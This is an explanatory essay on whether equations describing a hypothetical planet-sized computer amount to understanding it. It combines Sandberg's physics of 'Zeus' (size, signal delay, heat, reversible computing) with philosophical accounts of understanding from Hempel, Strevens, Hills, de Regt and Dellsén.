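# Does a mathematical description of a vast computing system count as understanding it?

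## What is the question, and what does it assume?

Whether a mathematical description of a thing amounts to understanding it is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. An imagined computer the size of a planet, which this report calls the vast system, is a hard case. Nobody has built such a machine, but engineers can write down much of its physics and, in principle, its design: how densely matter can store bits, how long a signal takes to cross the machine, and how much heat has to leave through the surface. They cannot imagine having its thoughts, and neither can anyone else, if imagining a thought means representing to oneself, from the inside, what it is like to think it. Do people who have the vast system's equations but cannot imagine any of its thoughts understand it?

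Both halves of the case appear in Sandberg's (1999) *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, which works out the limits that known physics sets on very large computers. Its section on size opens with a passage from David Zindell's novel *Neverness*, whose narrator recalls a being that handled whole sciences the way he might string words into a sentence. Immediately after the passage, the paper discusses gravity, signal delays and the pressure at which a ball of diamond collapses.

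Sandberg calls a computing system on the planetary scale or beyond a "Jupiter brain", a term he thought probably came from Perry Metzger. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, also thought the term most probably came from Metzger, on a private mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Bradbury himself coined "Matrioshka brain", which he announced in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999). He named it after the Russian nesting dolls because his design consists of shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the next shell in. The vast system is closer to a Jupiter brain, but the difference doesn't affect the philosophical question.

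Most people will be drawn to one of two answers. The first is that having the equations is understanding the system. Astronomers understand the Sun without needing to imagine being it, and it is not obvious why a computer should be held to a stricter standard. The second is that the equations are only bookkeeping. Someone who has them is like a clerk who has accurately recorded every payment a firm ever made but does not know what the firm sells, and so does not understand the business.

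### Describing, predicting, explaining and understanding

An electric kettle shows that these are four different things. Describing the kettle means listing what is there: a litre of water, a two-kilowatt heating element, a switch, and next to the switch a small disc made of two metals. Predicting it means saying correctly what it will do, which does not require looking inside. Someone who has timed the kettle every morning knows that it clicks off after about three minutes. An engineer can calculate nearly the same figure, since heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees takes about 335 kilojoules.

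Neither of them has explained why the kettle turns itself off. It turns off because steam from the boiling water passes down a channel and heats the disc. The disc's two metals expand by different amounts, so it snaps into a new shape and opens the switch.

A person can recite all this from the manual and still be unable to work out what would happen if somebody left the lid open. Someone who understands the kettle can work out that the steam will drift into the kitchen, the disc will stay too cool to snap, and the water will keep boiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Robert Nozick's distinction between explanation, which shows a thing's actual connections with other things, and understanding, which places it in a network of possibilities, including things that never happen. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, and some tie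 it more closely to explanation than Nozick did, but predicting what happens with the lid open is a fair test of it.

The feeling of having understood is a much worse test. Carl Hempel, whose work on scientific explanation dominated the field in the 1960s, distrusted talk of understanding because an answer can resolve a person's perplexity and still be worthless as science. Conspiracy theories, for example, are very good at resolving perplexity. The feeling is also weak evidence in the case of the vast system, where it could mislead in either direction. A physicist who is comfortable with the equations may feel that the description leaves nothing out, while a reader who finds them cold may feel that it misses everything.

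Epistemologists also separate understanding why something is so from understanding a thing. Understanding why concerns one fact or event, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example "I understand why the house burnt down". Understanding a thing, which philosophers call objectual understanding, concerns a whole subject or system whose parts depend on one another. A driver can understand why the car will not start (the battery is flat) and understand very little about cars. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither kind reduces to the other. If he is right, an engineer could correctly explain one event after another in the vast system, such as why a region overheated or why a message arrived late, and it would still be an open question whether she understands the system.

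Understanding a thing also comes in degrees. People say that one mechanic understands engines better than another, and they still call someone an expert after she turns out to be wrong about a detail. Baumberger (2019) builds this into his account in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*. On his view, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if she commits herself sufficiently to the theory. How well she understands it then depends on how far she can make use of the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. A person can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. She might have equations for the vast system that fit the facts perfectly, and be fully justified in trusting them, yet be able to do almost nothing with them. A yes or no answer to the opening question is therefore likely to leave out some of these differences.

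### The machine, its behaviour and its thoughts

"Understanding the system" can mean at least three things. A person might understand the machine, including its parts, layout, power supply and cooling. She might understand its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a given input and what it would have done if the input had been different. Or she might understand its thoughts, including what they are about and why one leads to the next.

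People often understand one aspect of a system without understanding another. The designer of a processor understands the chip but doesn't know what a customer's copy will be doing on a given day, because she doesn't know what program it will run. A child can understand a calculator's behaviour well enough to check her homework while knowing nothing about circuits. People understood one another's plans and grudges, often very well, long before anyone knew about nerve cells.

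The comparison with the Sun therefore supports only the claim that equations can give understanding of a physical object and how it behaves. It offers no support for a claim about understanding thoughts, because the Sun has none. The comparison with the clerk is most persuasive about thoughts. It is much less persuasive about the cooling system, because someone who has the right formulas and can use them seems to have exactly what an engineer means by understanding. The two quick answers may therefore both be correct, but about different objects.

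We also risk mistaking the description for the thing it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, the representation through which somebody understands it. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle. A person normally uses it to understand the streets, but she can also study the map's own colours and lettering. Equations can be studied in both ways too. A mathematician might prove that the vast system's equations always have a solution, and find a shorter form for them, but at that point she would have understood some mathematics rather than the system.

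### Three levels, with a pocket calculator

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels of description. A pocket calculator on which someone presses 7, +, 5 and = illustrates these levels.

The top level covers what the device computes and why. The calculator takes a pair of numbers to a single number, here 7 and 5 to 12. This operation has properties that don't depend on how the numbers are written: 5 and 7 also give 12, and adding 0 changes nothing. The "why" is the reason for having a machine that adds. Addition suits a user totalling a bill, because the order of the items should make no difference to the total and buying nothing should cost nothing. Multiplication also gives the same result in any order, but it would price a 7-euro lunch with no dessert at 7 times 0,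 or 0 euros.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's top level is also meant to explain why a device needs to compute a particular function, though many readers have taken it only to state what needs explaining. They argue that explaining this need means looking outside the mechanism, to the environment and the tasks there. For a calculator, one such task is adding up a restaurant bill.

The middle level concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it follows. One calculator might turn 7 and 5 into the binary numerals 0111 and 0101 and add them column by column from the right, carrying 1 from each of the first three columns, to get 1100, which is binary for 12. Another might compute the same function by keeping the numbers in decimal form and using the method children learn at school, writing 2 and carrying 1.

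The bottom level is physical. In the calculator it consists of transistors and their voltages, but the same procedure could run on very different parts. Daniel Hillis and Brian Silverman built a machine that plays tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

Marr thought that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Someone who knows the voltage at every point in the calculator knows a great deal at the bottom level, but she still has work to do before she can conclude that it is adding, let alone adding up a bill. Formulas for heat, delay and storage density in the vast system also belong at the bottom level, while a full design would reach into the middle. The question of what the system is computing, and why, belongs at the top. If an account of its thoughts belongs anywhere in Marr's scheme, much of it presumably belongs there too.

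### General and complete descriptions

"The equations of the vast system" can mean two very different documents. One is a general description, which holds for any machine of a given size and kind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on signal delays and heat in such machines, gives a typical example. A signal moving at the speed of light, c, takes at most 2R/c seconds to travel between two points in a sphere of radius R, and an average of 36R/35c seconds if the points are picked at random. For a sphere as large as Jupiter, these times are a little under half a second and about a quarter of a second. The formulas hold whatever the sphere is computing.

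Sandberg chooses this generality deliberately. He treats patterns of information "with no regard for the meaning" because which patterns count as meaningful depends on the observer or user. He also sets aside limits that come from software, including the difficulty of writing efficient and correct programs. These choices are sensible for a paper about physics. As a result, two computing planets of equal size and power would have the same general description even if one were working on a new theory of gravity and the other were multiplying random numbers.

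A complete description gives the full state of one particular machine at one moment, together with the rule that yields its next state. For a simple calculator, this means every bit in its memory and the way its circuits change those bits. Writing out the state of a machine with n bits of memory takes n binary digits, which is manageable when n is small. But a table listing every possible state with its successor needs 2 to the power n rows. Eight bits give 256 rows, and 300 bits give more rows than the observable universe has atoms, so in practice the rule has to be more compact than a table. For the vast system, even the state alone would fill a memory as large as the system's own, unless it compressed well.

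Somebody who denies that the equations give understanding could therefore be making either of two complaints. One is that a general description, which may fit on a few pages that a student can master in a term, leaves out everything that distinguishes this machine from others of its size, including whatever it is thinking. The other is that no human being could read a complete description of the machine's own state and workings. More information would address the first complaint but could hardly address the second.

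### That the system has thoughts

The opening question assumes that the vast system thinks, which physics alone does not establish. According to the computational theory of mind, a family of views in philosophy, the mind is an information-processing system and thinking is a form of computation. If one of these views is correct, a computer the size of a planet could think. That does not mean any particular one would, and the planet multiplying random numbers is a poor candidate.

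Writers on these machines sometimes treat computing capacity as capacity for thought. Bradbury credited a Matrioshka brain with at least a thousand trillion times the "thought capacity" of the whole human population. A figure like that is an estimate of computing capacity, and only someone who already accepts that enough of the right computing is thinking can treat it as an estimate of thought. The case assumes, for the sake of argument, that the vast system has thoughts. If it had none, there would be no thoughts for anyone to fail to imagine, and the question would be only about the machine and its behaviour.

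The case also assumes two things that size does not guarantee. The first is that the system is a single mind. Sandberg describes his largest machines as the extremes of what "an individual being or a culture" can become, and a planet that ran several billion minds much like ours would be a culture. Each inhabitant's thoughts might be easy to imagine. The second is that humans cannot imagine any of this single mind's thoughts, including whatever it does when it adds 7 and 5. This is a weaker claim than that of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who held that superhuman minds are unknowable, because a person who cannot imagine having a thought may still be able to find out what it is about.

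## What can mathematics say about a computer the size of a planet?

Sandberg's 1999 paper ends with sketches of three enormous computers, and he calls the planet-sized one Zeus. It is a ball of nearly solid, diamond-like carbon. A shield around it blocks radiation and carries radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. The carbon would come from the cores of gas giants or from matter lifted off a star. Nobody knows how to build it, but the design uses known physics, so anyone can check the figures and find that most are right but one is wrong by a factor of a billion.

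### Size and material

Sandberg gives the size of Zeus as 9,000 km, which must be the radius to match the mass he states. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 3.05 × 10²¹ cubic metres. At the density of diamond, roughly 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, its mass is 1.07 × 10²⁵ kilograms, or 1.8 Earths, which is the figure in the paper. If 9,000 km were the diameter, the mass would be one eighth of that. Zeus is therefore 18,000 km across, wider than the Earth but far smaller than Jupiter.

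Gravity stops the computer from being much larger. Sandberg estimates the pressure at which diamond collapses by dividing the energy of one chemical bond (6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) by the cube of the bond's length (154 trillionths of a metre). The result is 1.64 × 10¹¹ pascals, about 1.6 million atmospheres. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is 2πGρ²R²/3, where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. This pressure reaches the collapse value at a radius of about 9,760 km and is 85 per cent of that value at 9,000 km. Halving the material's density would double the greatest possible radius. The estimate is rough, but it clearly rules out a diamond computer the size of Jupiter unless something besides the strength of diamond holds it up.

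### Mostly wiring

Zeus consists of nodes, each of which is a processor, a memory store or both. Its circuits switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, so Sandberg makes each node 0.3 millimetres wide, about the largest size at which its parts can stay synchronised.

He gives each node a hundred links, 99 to neighbours and one to somewhere remote. A few long links are enough to join any two nodes by a short chain of intermediaries, a pattern that network theorists call a small world. Each long link is a tenth of a micrometre thick and, on average, 12,000 km long. Two nodes share each one, so a single node accounts for about 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres of long-distance wiring, about 2,200 times the 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres that the node itself occupies. Links fill more than 99.9 per cent of Zeus, and all the processing and memory hardware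 fits into a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

The layer would be no thicker in a larger machine. Doubling the radius doubles the length of every long link, so each node needs twice as much wiring. The sphere has eight times the volume but room for only four times as many nodes. On these assumptions, computing power grows with a planet's surface area rather than its volume.

The paper's error is in the number of nodes. The layer has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, which is enough for 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, but Sandberg gives 5 × 10³⁷. His figure is a billion times too high, and a cubic kilometre contains a billion cubic metres, so he may have mixed up the two units. He appears to confuse metres with kilometres elsewhere, giving the solar system a radius of 7.375 × 10⁹ metres, which is Pluto's greatest distance from the Sun in kilometres. The error in the node count carries over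 into two other figures. His figure for storage is also too high, though by much less.

| Zeus | In the paper | Recalculated from its own assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Links | 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Operations per second, at one per node per picosecond | up to 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Storage, if every node were memory | up to 10⁴⁷ bits | 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits |

The number of operations could be much higher, because a node of this size would probably contain many small processors working in parallel. The storage figure also depends on the technology, and is based here on about ten atoms per bit. The Bekenstein bound sets a far higher limit that applies to any technology. It caps the information in a region at about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the region's mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. For Zeus this comes to 2.5 × 10⁷⁵ bits.

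### Why distant parts cannot work in step

The formulas for signal delay in a Jupiter-sized sphere, 2R/c for the longest crossing and 36R/35c for the average, apply to Zeus too. With its smaller radius they give 0.06 and 0.03 seconds. (Zeus's own nodes all lie near the surface, which raises their average to 0.04.)

These times, though short for a person, are very long for a circuit. A one-gigahertz circuit performs a billion steps a second, or about 30 million during an average crossing. If all of Zeus ran on a single clock, with enough time between ticks for a signal to travel from one side to the other, the clock could tick only about 17 times a second. At one gigahertz, the same requirement would limit a ball to 30 centimetres across.

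Information from a distant region of Zeus is therefore tens of millions of steps old when it arrives. A processor that waited for a distant answer before each step would be idle almost all the time, so the regions have to do most of their work independently and exchange results occasionally. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* suggests a hierarchy in which small groups of processors stay synchronized and larger groups coordinate more slowly.

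Sandberg compares systems by dividing their length by the distance a signal covers in one working cycle. The ratio is about 1 for the human brain, about 3 for the internet and 40 billion for Zeus. Sandberg thinks Zeus could still be a single mind, because a mind can run on many timescales at once. In people, fast low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and slower ones intervene when needed. The human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, and he calculates that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could extend about 30,000 km, well beyond the size of Zeus, before light delays began to slow it down.

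The delay formula implies that any thought that requires sending a question from one side of Zeus to the other and getting an answer back must take at least 0.12 seconds. We can't learn from the formula whether Zeus ever has such a thought, or what it would be about.

### How much it can forget

Better engineering can eliminate much of the heat that computers produce, but a computer that erases information must always produce some. When a circuit sets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, two possible states become one. This lowers the circuit's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the circuit must release heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings. The minimum heat for each erased bit, called Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm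 room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

That is a tiny amount, but Zeus would erase a great many bits and can lose heat only through its surface. A perfectly black surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 459 watts per square metre. Zeus has just over 10¹⁵ square metres of surface, so it radiates 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly a billionth of the Sun's output. Dividing this by the heat per bit gives a maximum of 1.6 × 10³⁸ erasures a second.

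This calculation assumes that the circuits and the surface are at 300 kelvins, that no heat arrives from outside, and that all of Zeus's heat comes from erasing bits, with each erasure releasing the least heat physics allows. Real circuits release more heat per erasure, which would lower the limit, while radiators larger than the planet's surface would raise it.

The permitted power averages only 0.15 milliwatts per cubic metre over the whole volume. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the human brain at 14,300 watts per cubic metre. A ball of working brain tissue the size of Zeus, cooled only by radiation from its surface, would have to reach about 29,000 kelvins to get rid of its heat, roughly five times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Cooling also limits much smaller machines. *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011) derives the size of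 a very large computer installation from the power that air or water can carry away per unit of volume.

The maximum erasure rate rises with the cube of the temperature, because the power a surface radiates is proportional to T⁴ and the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to T. Sandberg still keeps Zeus at 4 kelvins, barely warmer than empty space. He correctly calculates that at this temperature it radiates a net 10¹⁰ watts and can erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. That is about 600,000 times fewer than at 300 kelvins, but Zeus needs far less power, and thermal noise almost never flips a bit held in place by a molecular bond.

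If each node takes a trillion steps a second, a Zeus at 4 kelvins can erase only one bit in about every 200 million steps. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. Sandberg therefore designs Zeus mainly with reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs.

For example, a machine that adds 7 and 5 and keeps only the 12 has lost information, since 12 could also have come from 8 and 4. If it also keeps the 5, the 7 can be recovered, so nothing has been erased and Landauer's limit does not apply. A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, but the machine can clear them without erasing anything. It copies the final answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the working to its blank starting state. Sandberg cites the physicist Charles Bennett's result that any ordinary computation can be made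 reversible with a modest increase in time and memory.

Running slowly reduces the heat further. In an example from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, cutting the speed to 3 per cent cuts the heat from each cubic metre to a thousandth. A passively cooled ball of this circuitry could then have a radius of 470 kilometres instead of 470 metres. It would do about 30 million times as much computing in total, despite its slower parts.

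The machine must still erase some information. Correcting an error requires erasure because several faulty states have to become the same correct state. Taking in information from an unpredictable world eventually requires more, since the machine cannot reverse outside events to clear its records of them. Sandberg remarks that a planet-sized civilisation could save energy by ignoring the outside world completely.

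Sending messages also takes energy. Noise sets a minimum energy for each bit sent, and Sandberg concludes that Zeus's links would need an effective noise temperature below 10⁻¹³ kelvins for each to carry a million bits a second. With the corrected number of links, the requirement is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ kelvins. This is still much colder than Zeus, although the machine could recover and reuse most of the energy in its signals.

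### Limits that cleverness does not remove

Sandberg's equations concern hardware, and a sufficiently intelligent machine might find a way around them. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, compiled by the economist Robin Hanson in 1998, includes comments on Vinge's claim that nobody can know what lies beyond the arrival of superhuman minds. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, objected to the idea that there is no point in asking what such minds will do because they will do whatever physics allows. He argued that people do not yet know everything that physics allows or forbids, and that they can find out more without knowing how the machine works.

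His first example was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. This is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever signal faster than light. His second was a 1982 theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, but it took them half a century to notice that those facts ruled out copying.

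Nielsen then turned to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. He chose a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. In the easy version, the task is to find the output of a logic circuit, given its inputs and a complete diagram. A computer can work through the gates one by one. In the succinct version, a short program replaces the diagram. It takes the number of any gate and returns what the gate does and where its wires go. A program that accepts 160-bit gate numbers can describe a circuit with about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ gates.

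With one gate per operation, perfectly divided work and enough memory, the recalculated Zeus would evaluate that circuit in about eleven months. Each additional bit in the gate numbers doubles the time. At 300 bits, Zeus would need more than 10⁴² years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle gate numbers only ten bits longer in the same time.

A cleverer method would not overcome this, because the theorem covers every method, including any that humans have never thought of. The proof applies to ordinary deterministic computers. For quantum computers the claim is a widely held conjecture, although Nielsen wrote that it had been proved. The theorem also concerns the worst cases, so it does not rule out a machine that solves many particular circuits quickly, and those may be the only ones the machine ever needs to solve. Complexity theory can therefore show that some tasks are beyond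 Zeus, but it leaves open almost everything Zeus might actually do.

Nielsen (1998) accepted that humans might be unable to follow some machines step by step. In a July email, *Re: The Singularity*, he gave an argument, which he called plausible though not watertight, that no classical computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate certain quantum systems of a few hundred quantum bits. The next day he added that this need not prevent a more general kind of understanding. Peter Shor had devised a method for factoring very large numbers on a quantum computer and had proved that it works, although no human could follow such a computation in detail. Nielsen compared this with thermodynamics, which gives general principles for systems whose detailed mechanics nobody can track.

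The comparison is a good one, and it also shows where a general description falls short. Thermodynamics gives the pressure of the air in a room without tracking where any one molecule is going, which hardly anyone wants to know. With a mind, people usually do want to know what it is thinking and why it decided as it did. They cannot learn this from a general description, because it is the same for every machine of that size and kind.

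| Question about a machine like Zeus | What the general description answers |
|---|---|
| How much heat can it lose? | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts at 300 kelvins, enough for at most 1.6 × 10³⁸ erasures a second |
| How long does a signal take to cross it? | At most 0.06 seconds by the direct route, and 0.03 on average |
| How much can it remember? | About 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits in this design, and no more than 2.5 × 10⁷⁵ in any design of the same mass and radius |
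| Which problems are out of its reach? | The worst large cases of problems such as Succinct Circuit Value, and any task that needs signals faster than light |
| What is it thinking now? | No answer: the formulas specify neither its present state nor what that state is about |
| Why did it choose this plan? | No answer: that depends on its aims, the information it had and how it compared the alternatives |

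## What does understanding something require?

Philosophers disagree about what a person needs, besides correct information, to understand something. We can compare their accounts by asking why the vast system's distant parts do not work in step and why the system chose a certain plan.

Suppose the system is 18,000 km across, like Zeus, and its processors take a billion steps a second. A message sent straight through the planet then takes at least 60 million steps. Suppose also that the system can put a new bank of radiators at its north pole or on its equator, and that it picks the pole because it expects to do most of next year's computing near there and the radiators will remove the heat. No human has found this out yet.

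### Having an explanation

An old answer is that understanding a thing means having an explanation of it. Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* quotes a reading of Aristotle in which a person who understands a thing grasps its cause or explanation.

Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument. Its premises state at least one law of nature and some particular circumstances, and its conclusion is that the event in question happened. Anyone who follows the argument can see that the event was to be expected, and Hempel held that this is the sense in which explanations give understanding. The vast system's delays fit the pattern well. The law is that no signal travels faster than light. The circumstances are that two processors are 18,000 km apart and each takes a step every billionth of a second. It follows that a message between them takes at least 60 million steps.

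This account is attractive because people can check an argument, whether or not it gives anyone a feeling of insight. But some sound arguments from laws derive a cause from its effect, and so fail to explain the cause. In a well-known example, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun let us derive the length of the pole's shadow, and this explains the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, someone who times a message across the vast system at 0.06 seconds can derive that the system is 18,000 km across, but this doesn't explain why it is that wide.

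A complete description would also meet Hempel's standard for explaining why the machine chose the pole. The laws of physics and the machine's exact state a second before the decision imply which signals reach the construction equipment. If the laws involve chance, they may imply only that those signals were very probable, which Hempel also accepted. No human could read this derivation, and it would not mention radiators or next year's work. It would end in a list of voltages, and somebody would have to add that these voltages amount to an order to build at the pole.

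Michael Strevens's "simple view" adds a requirement on the person, who has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, treats this view as a particularly clear example of the explanatory approach. Grasping is more than knowing. In an example of Strevens's that Târziu (2018) reports in *Can we have mathematical understanding of physical phenomena?*, a person grasps that the cat is on the mat when she is fully aware of the cat, the mat and where they are in relation to each other. To grasp an explanation, she has to see that its parts fit together properly, for instance as a valid argument, and that things are as those parts describe.

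Strevens is also stricter than Hempel about what an explanation contains. In *Depth* (2008), he argues that it should leave out every causal detail that made no difference to whether the event occurred. Almost none of the vast system's 10⁴⁵ or so bits probably made a difference to where the radiators went. With the rest removed, the explanation might consist of a forecast of next year's work and an aim of keeping cool. On this view, a person who has the complete description does not understand the choice until somebody extracts the explanation from it and she grasps that explanation.

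Kareem Khalifa requires less. On his definition, a person minimally understands why something is so if she believes that a certain factor explains it and that belief is approximately true. If a reliable informant told her that the system predicts a busy year near the pole, she would understand the choice a little without seeing any equations. Her understanding would improve as she learned more of the explanation and came to know it as scientists do, by testing it against rival explanations. Khalifa argues mainly that his account is simpler, because if knowledge of explanations is enough to account for understanding, philosophers don't need a separate theory of it. Many of them think his account makes understanding too easy to achieve.

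### Being able to use the explanation

Duncan Pritchard imagines his young son asking why their house burnt down. Pritchard tells him that faulty wiring caused it, and the boy believes him. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows why the house burnt down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), argues that what somebody like this boy lacks is "cognitive control" over the connection between the fact and its reason. A person who understands why something is so can normally do six things:

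- follow another person's explanation of it
- explain it in her own words
- work out the fact from the reason, so that someone who knows the system's width and the speed of light can conclude that its parts will be out of step
- work out a similar fact from a similar reason, for instance that messages across a machine twice as wide will take at least 120 million steps
- give the right reason when she hears only the fact
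- give the right reason for a similar fact, for instance that a machine whose parts do keep in step at this speed must be no more than about 30 centimetres across

A student who has the delay formula and can divide will manage all six. So on Hills's account, the general description is enough to understand the delays, as long as the student can use it and hasn't merely memorised it.

The choice of the pole is much harder. An engineer with the complete description and a second computer large enough to run it can predict from the machine's state before the decision that it will choose the pole. Prediction is one item on Hills's list. But she cannot explain the choice in her own words or say what the system would have done if it had expected a busy year on the equator. To find that out, she would have to change what the system expected and run the machine again, and she doesn't know which bits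 hold that expectation. A colleague who has heard the reason for the choice can answer immediately without the equations.

Khalifa objects that Hills's abilities add nothing new, because anyone who properly knows a correct explanation already has all the abilities that understanding involves. On his view, the boy simply knows very little of the explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* makes a related argument that understanding consists of knowing what depends on what and is no special skill. People show this knowledge when they correctly infer what would have happened in other circumstances.

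Siegel raises a different objection in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*. He thinks understanding is a state of mind that gives people such abilities, and that philosophers who identify it with the abilities are repeating the mistake of behaviourism. We judge whether others understand by what they can do, but we also judge whether they are in pain by what they do, and pain is not the same thing as the behaviour. This is a fair point about what understanding is, though it makes little difference to the engineer, who lacks the abilities and gives no other sign of having the state.

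### Seeing what follows without calculating

A physicist can often tell what a gas will do before she calculates anything. She knows that heating it in a sealed tin makes its molecules move faster and hit the sides harder and more often, so the pressure rises. De Regt and Dieks (2003) make this kind of skill central to their account in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. They call a theory T intelligible to scientists in a context C if they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". On their account, scientists can understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it that also meets the usual logical, methodological and empirical standards.

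De Regt and Dieks imagine an oracle whose predictions always come true. It would be extremely useful, but it would give scientists no insight into how anything happens, which they also want from science. An engineer who can only run the vast system's complete description and read off the result is in much the same position.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends on context. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists' skills determine which qualities make a theory intelligible to them. Many of Newton's contemporaries could make no sense of a force that acts across empty space, while physicists a century later used the idea comfortably. Physicists who have spent years with quantum mechanics can often tell roughly how an atom will behave before they calculate it, so by this criterion the theory is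 intelligible to them, even though Richard Feynman once said, in a remark Höhl quotes, that nobody understands it.

The most serious objection concerns truth. De Regt's later paper *Scientific understanding* (2015) makes intelligibility the crucial condition for understanding and drops the requirement that the theory be true. A false theory can be very easy to think with, so philosophers who hold that understanding is factive, meaning that only a true account can provide it, find this too permissive. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* argues that a good account should also describe how a person gets from having an explanation to understanding the phenomenon, since this step is the real achievement. De Regt and Dieks give a way to recognise people who have taken the step, but they don't describe how those people took it.

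The vast system's delays pass the test easily. Anyone who knows that signals have a top speed can see that a wider machine or a faster processor will make information from its distant parts more out of date. But nobody can look at 10⁴⁵ bits and see roughly what the machine will decide. To understand the choice of the pole, humans would need a theory at another level, perhaps that the system puts radiators wherever it expects the most heat. If that theory fitted the system's behaviour, a person could use it to guess the next site without running anything.

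### Knowing what depends on what

Dellsén thinks a person can understand something without having any explanation of it. On his account, she understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The model need only cover the parts of the phenomenon that matter in the context, and the more accurate and comprehensive it is, the better she understands.

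Dellsén defines a model as a structure with an interpretation, so equations don't qualify until someone specifies what their symbols represent. We learn nothing about a planet from the expression 2R/c unless we know that R is the planet's radius and c is the speed of light. A string of 10⁴⁵ zeros and ones would also need an interpretation. Dellsén also distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding its subject. A historian may understand the phlogiston theory of heat perfectly, but the theory gives her little understanding of heat because it is badly wrong.

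Dellsén's argument against the explanatory accounts rests on examples. In one, which he adapts from Jonathan Kvanvig, a device gives an electron an even chance of going left or right. If it goes left, nothing explains why. Still, a physicist who learns that the outcome is pure chance understands the device better than one still looking for a hidden cause. Khalifa has replied that the probabilities do explain the outcome. Dellsén answers with a case in which the electron was a trillion times more likely to go right but went left. The probabilities explain that path very badly, but the physicist understands the device just as well.

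Another example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. The model explained why hydrogen gives off light of certain wavelengths. Bohr assumed that the orbits were fixed and did not explain why, but physicists still say he improved their understanding of the atom.

Dellsén also discusses a thought experiment of Galileo's. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, heavier stones do not fall faster. The argument doesn't show what acceleration does depend on, so it explains very little. Khalifa thinks it provides only "proto-understanding", which helps people choose between explanations and need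 not include any understanding at all. Dellsén thinks it plainly gives some understanding, because the person now knows that a stone's acceleration does not depend on its weight.

If Dellsén is right, the general description of the vast system contributes more to understanding than it first appears to. It shows that the shortest possible delay depends on distance, and not on what the system is thinking or how clever its software is. Once somebody supplies the key, the complete description is as accurate and comprehensive as a model can be, so a person who grasped it would understand the system as well as anyone could. Whether anyone could do so depends on what "grasps" means, which Dellsén deliberately leaves open. He requires only that the person can somehow represent the model in her mind, but no human can do that with 10⁴⁵ bits. She could represent a much smaller model in which the choice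 of site depends on the forecast and the forecast depends on the schedule of work.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, argue that such a model can be accurate and comprehensive and still be too crude. Their example is a standard pair of equations for x hares and y lynx:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here α is the hares' natural growth rate, β the rate at which lynx kill them, δ the growth of the lynx population for each hare eaten, and γ the lynx's death rate. A diagram with arrows could correctly show which of these things affect which. It would have no faults by Dellsén's two measures. But it would not show that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with more hares always leading to more lynx, which is a large part of what an ecologist understands. Linnemann and Michels therefore add a measure of how much of the established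 scientific models the person's model preserves. They accept that a crude diagram can be valuable alongside the equations, because it helps people recognise the same pattern elsewhere.

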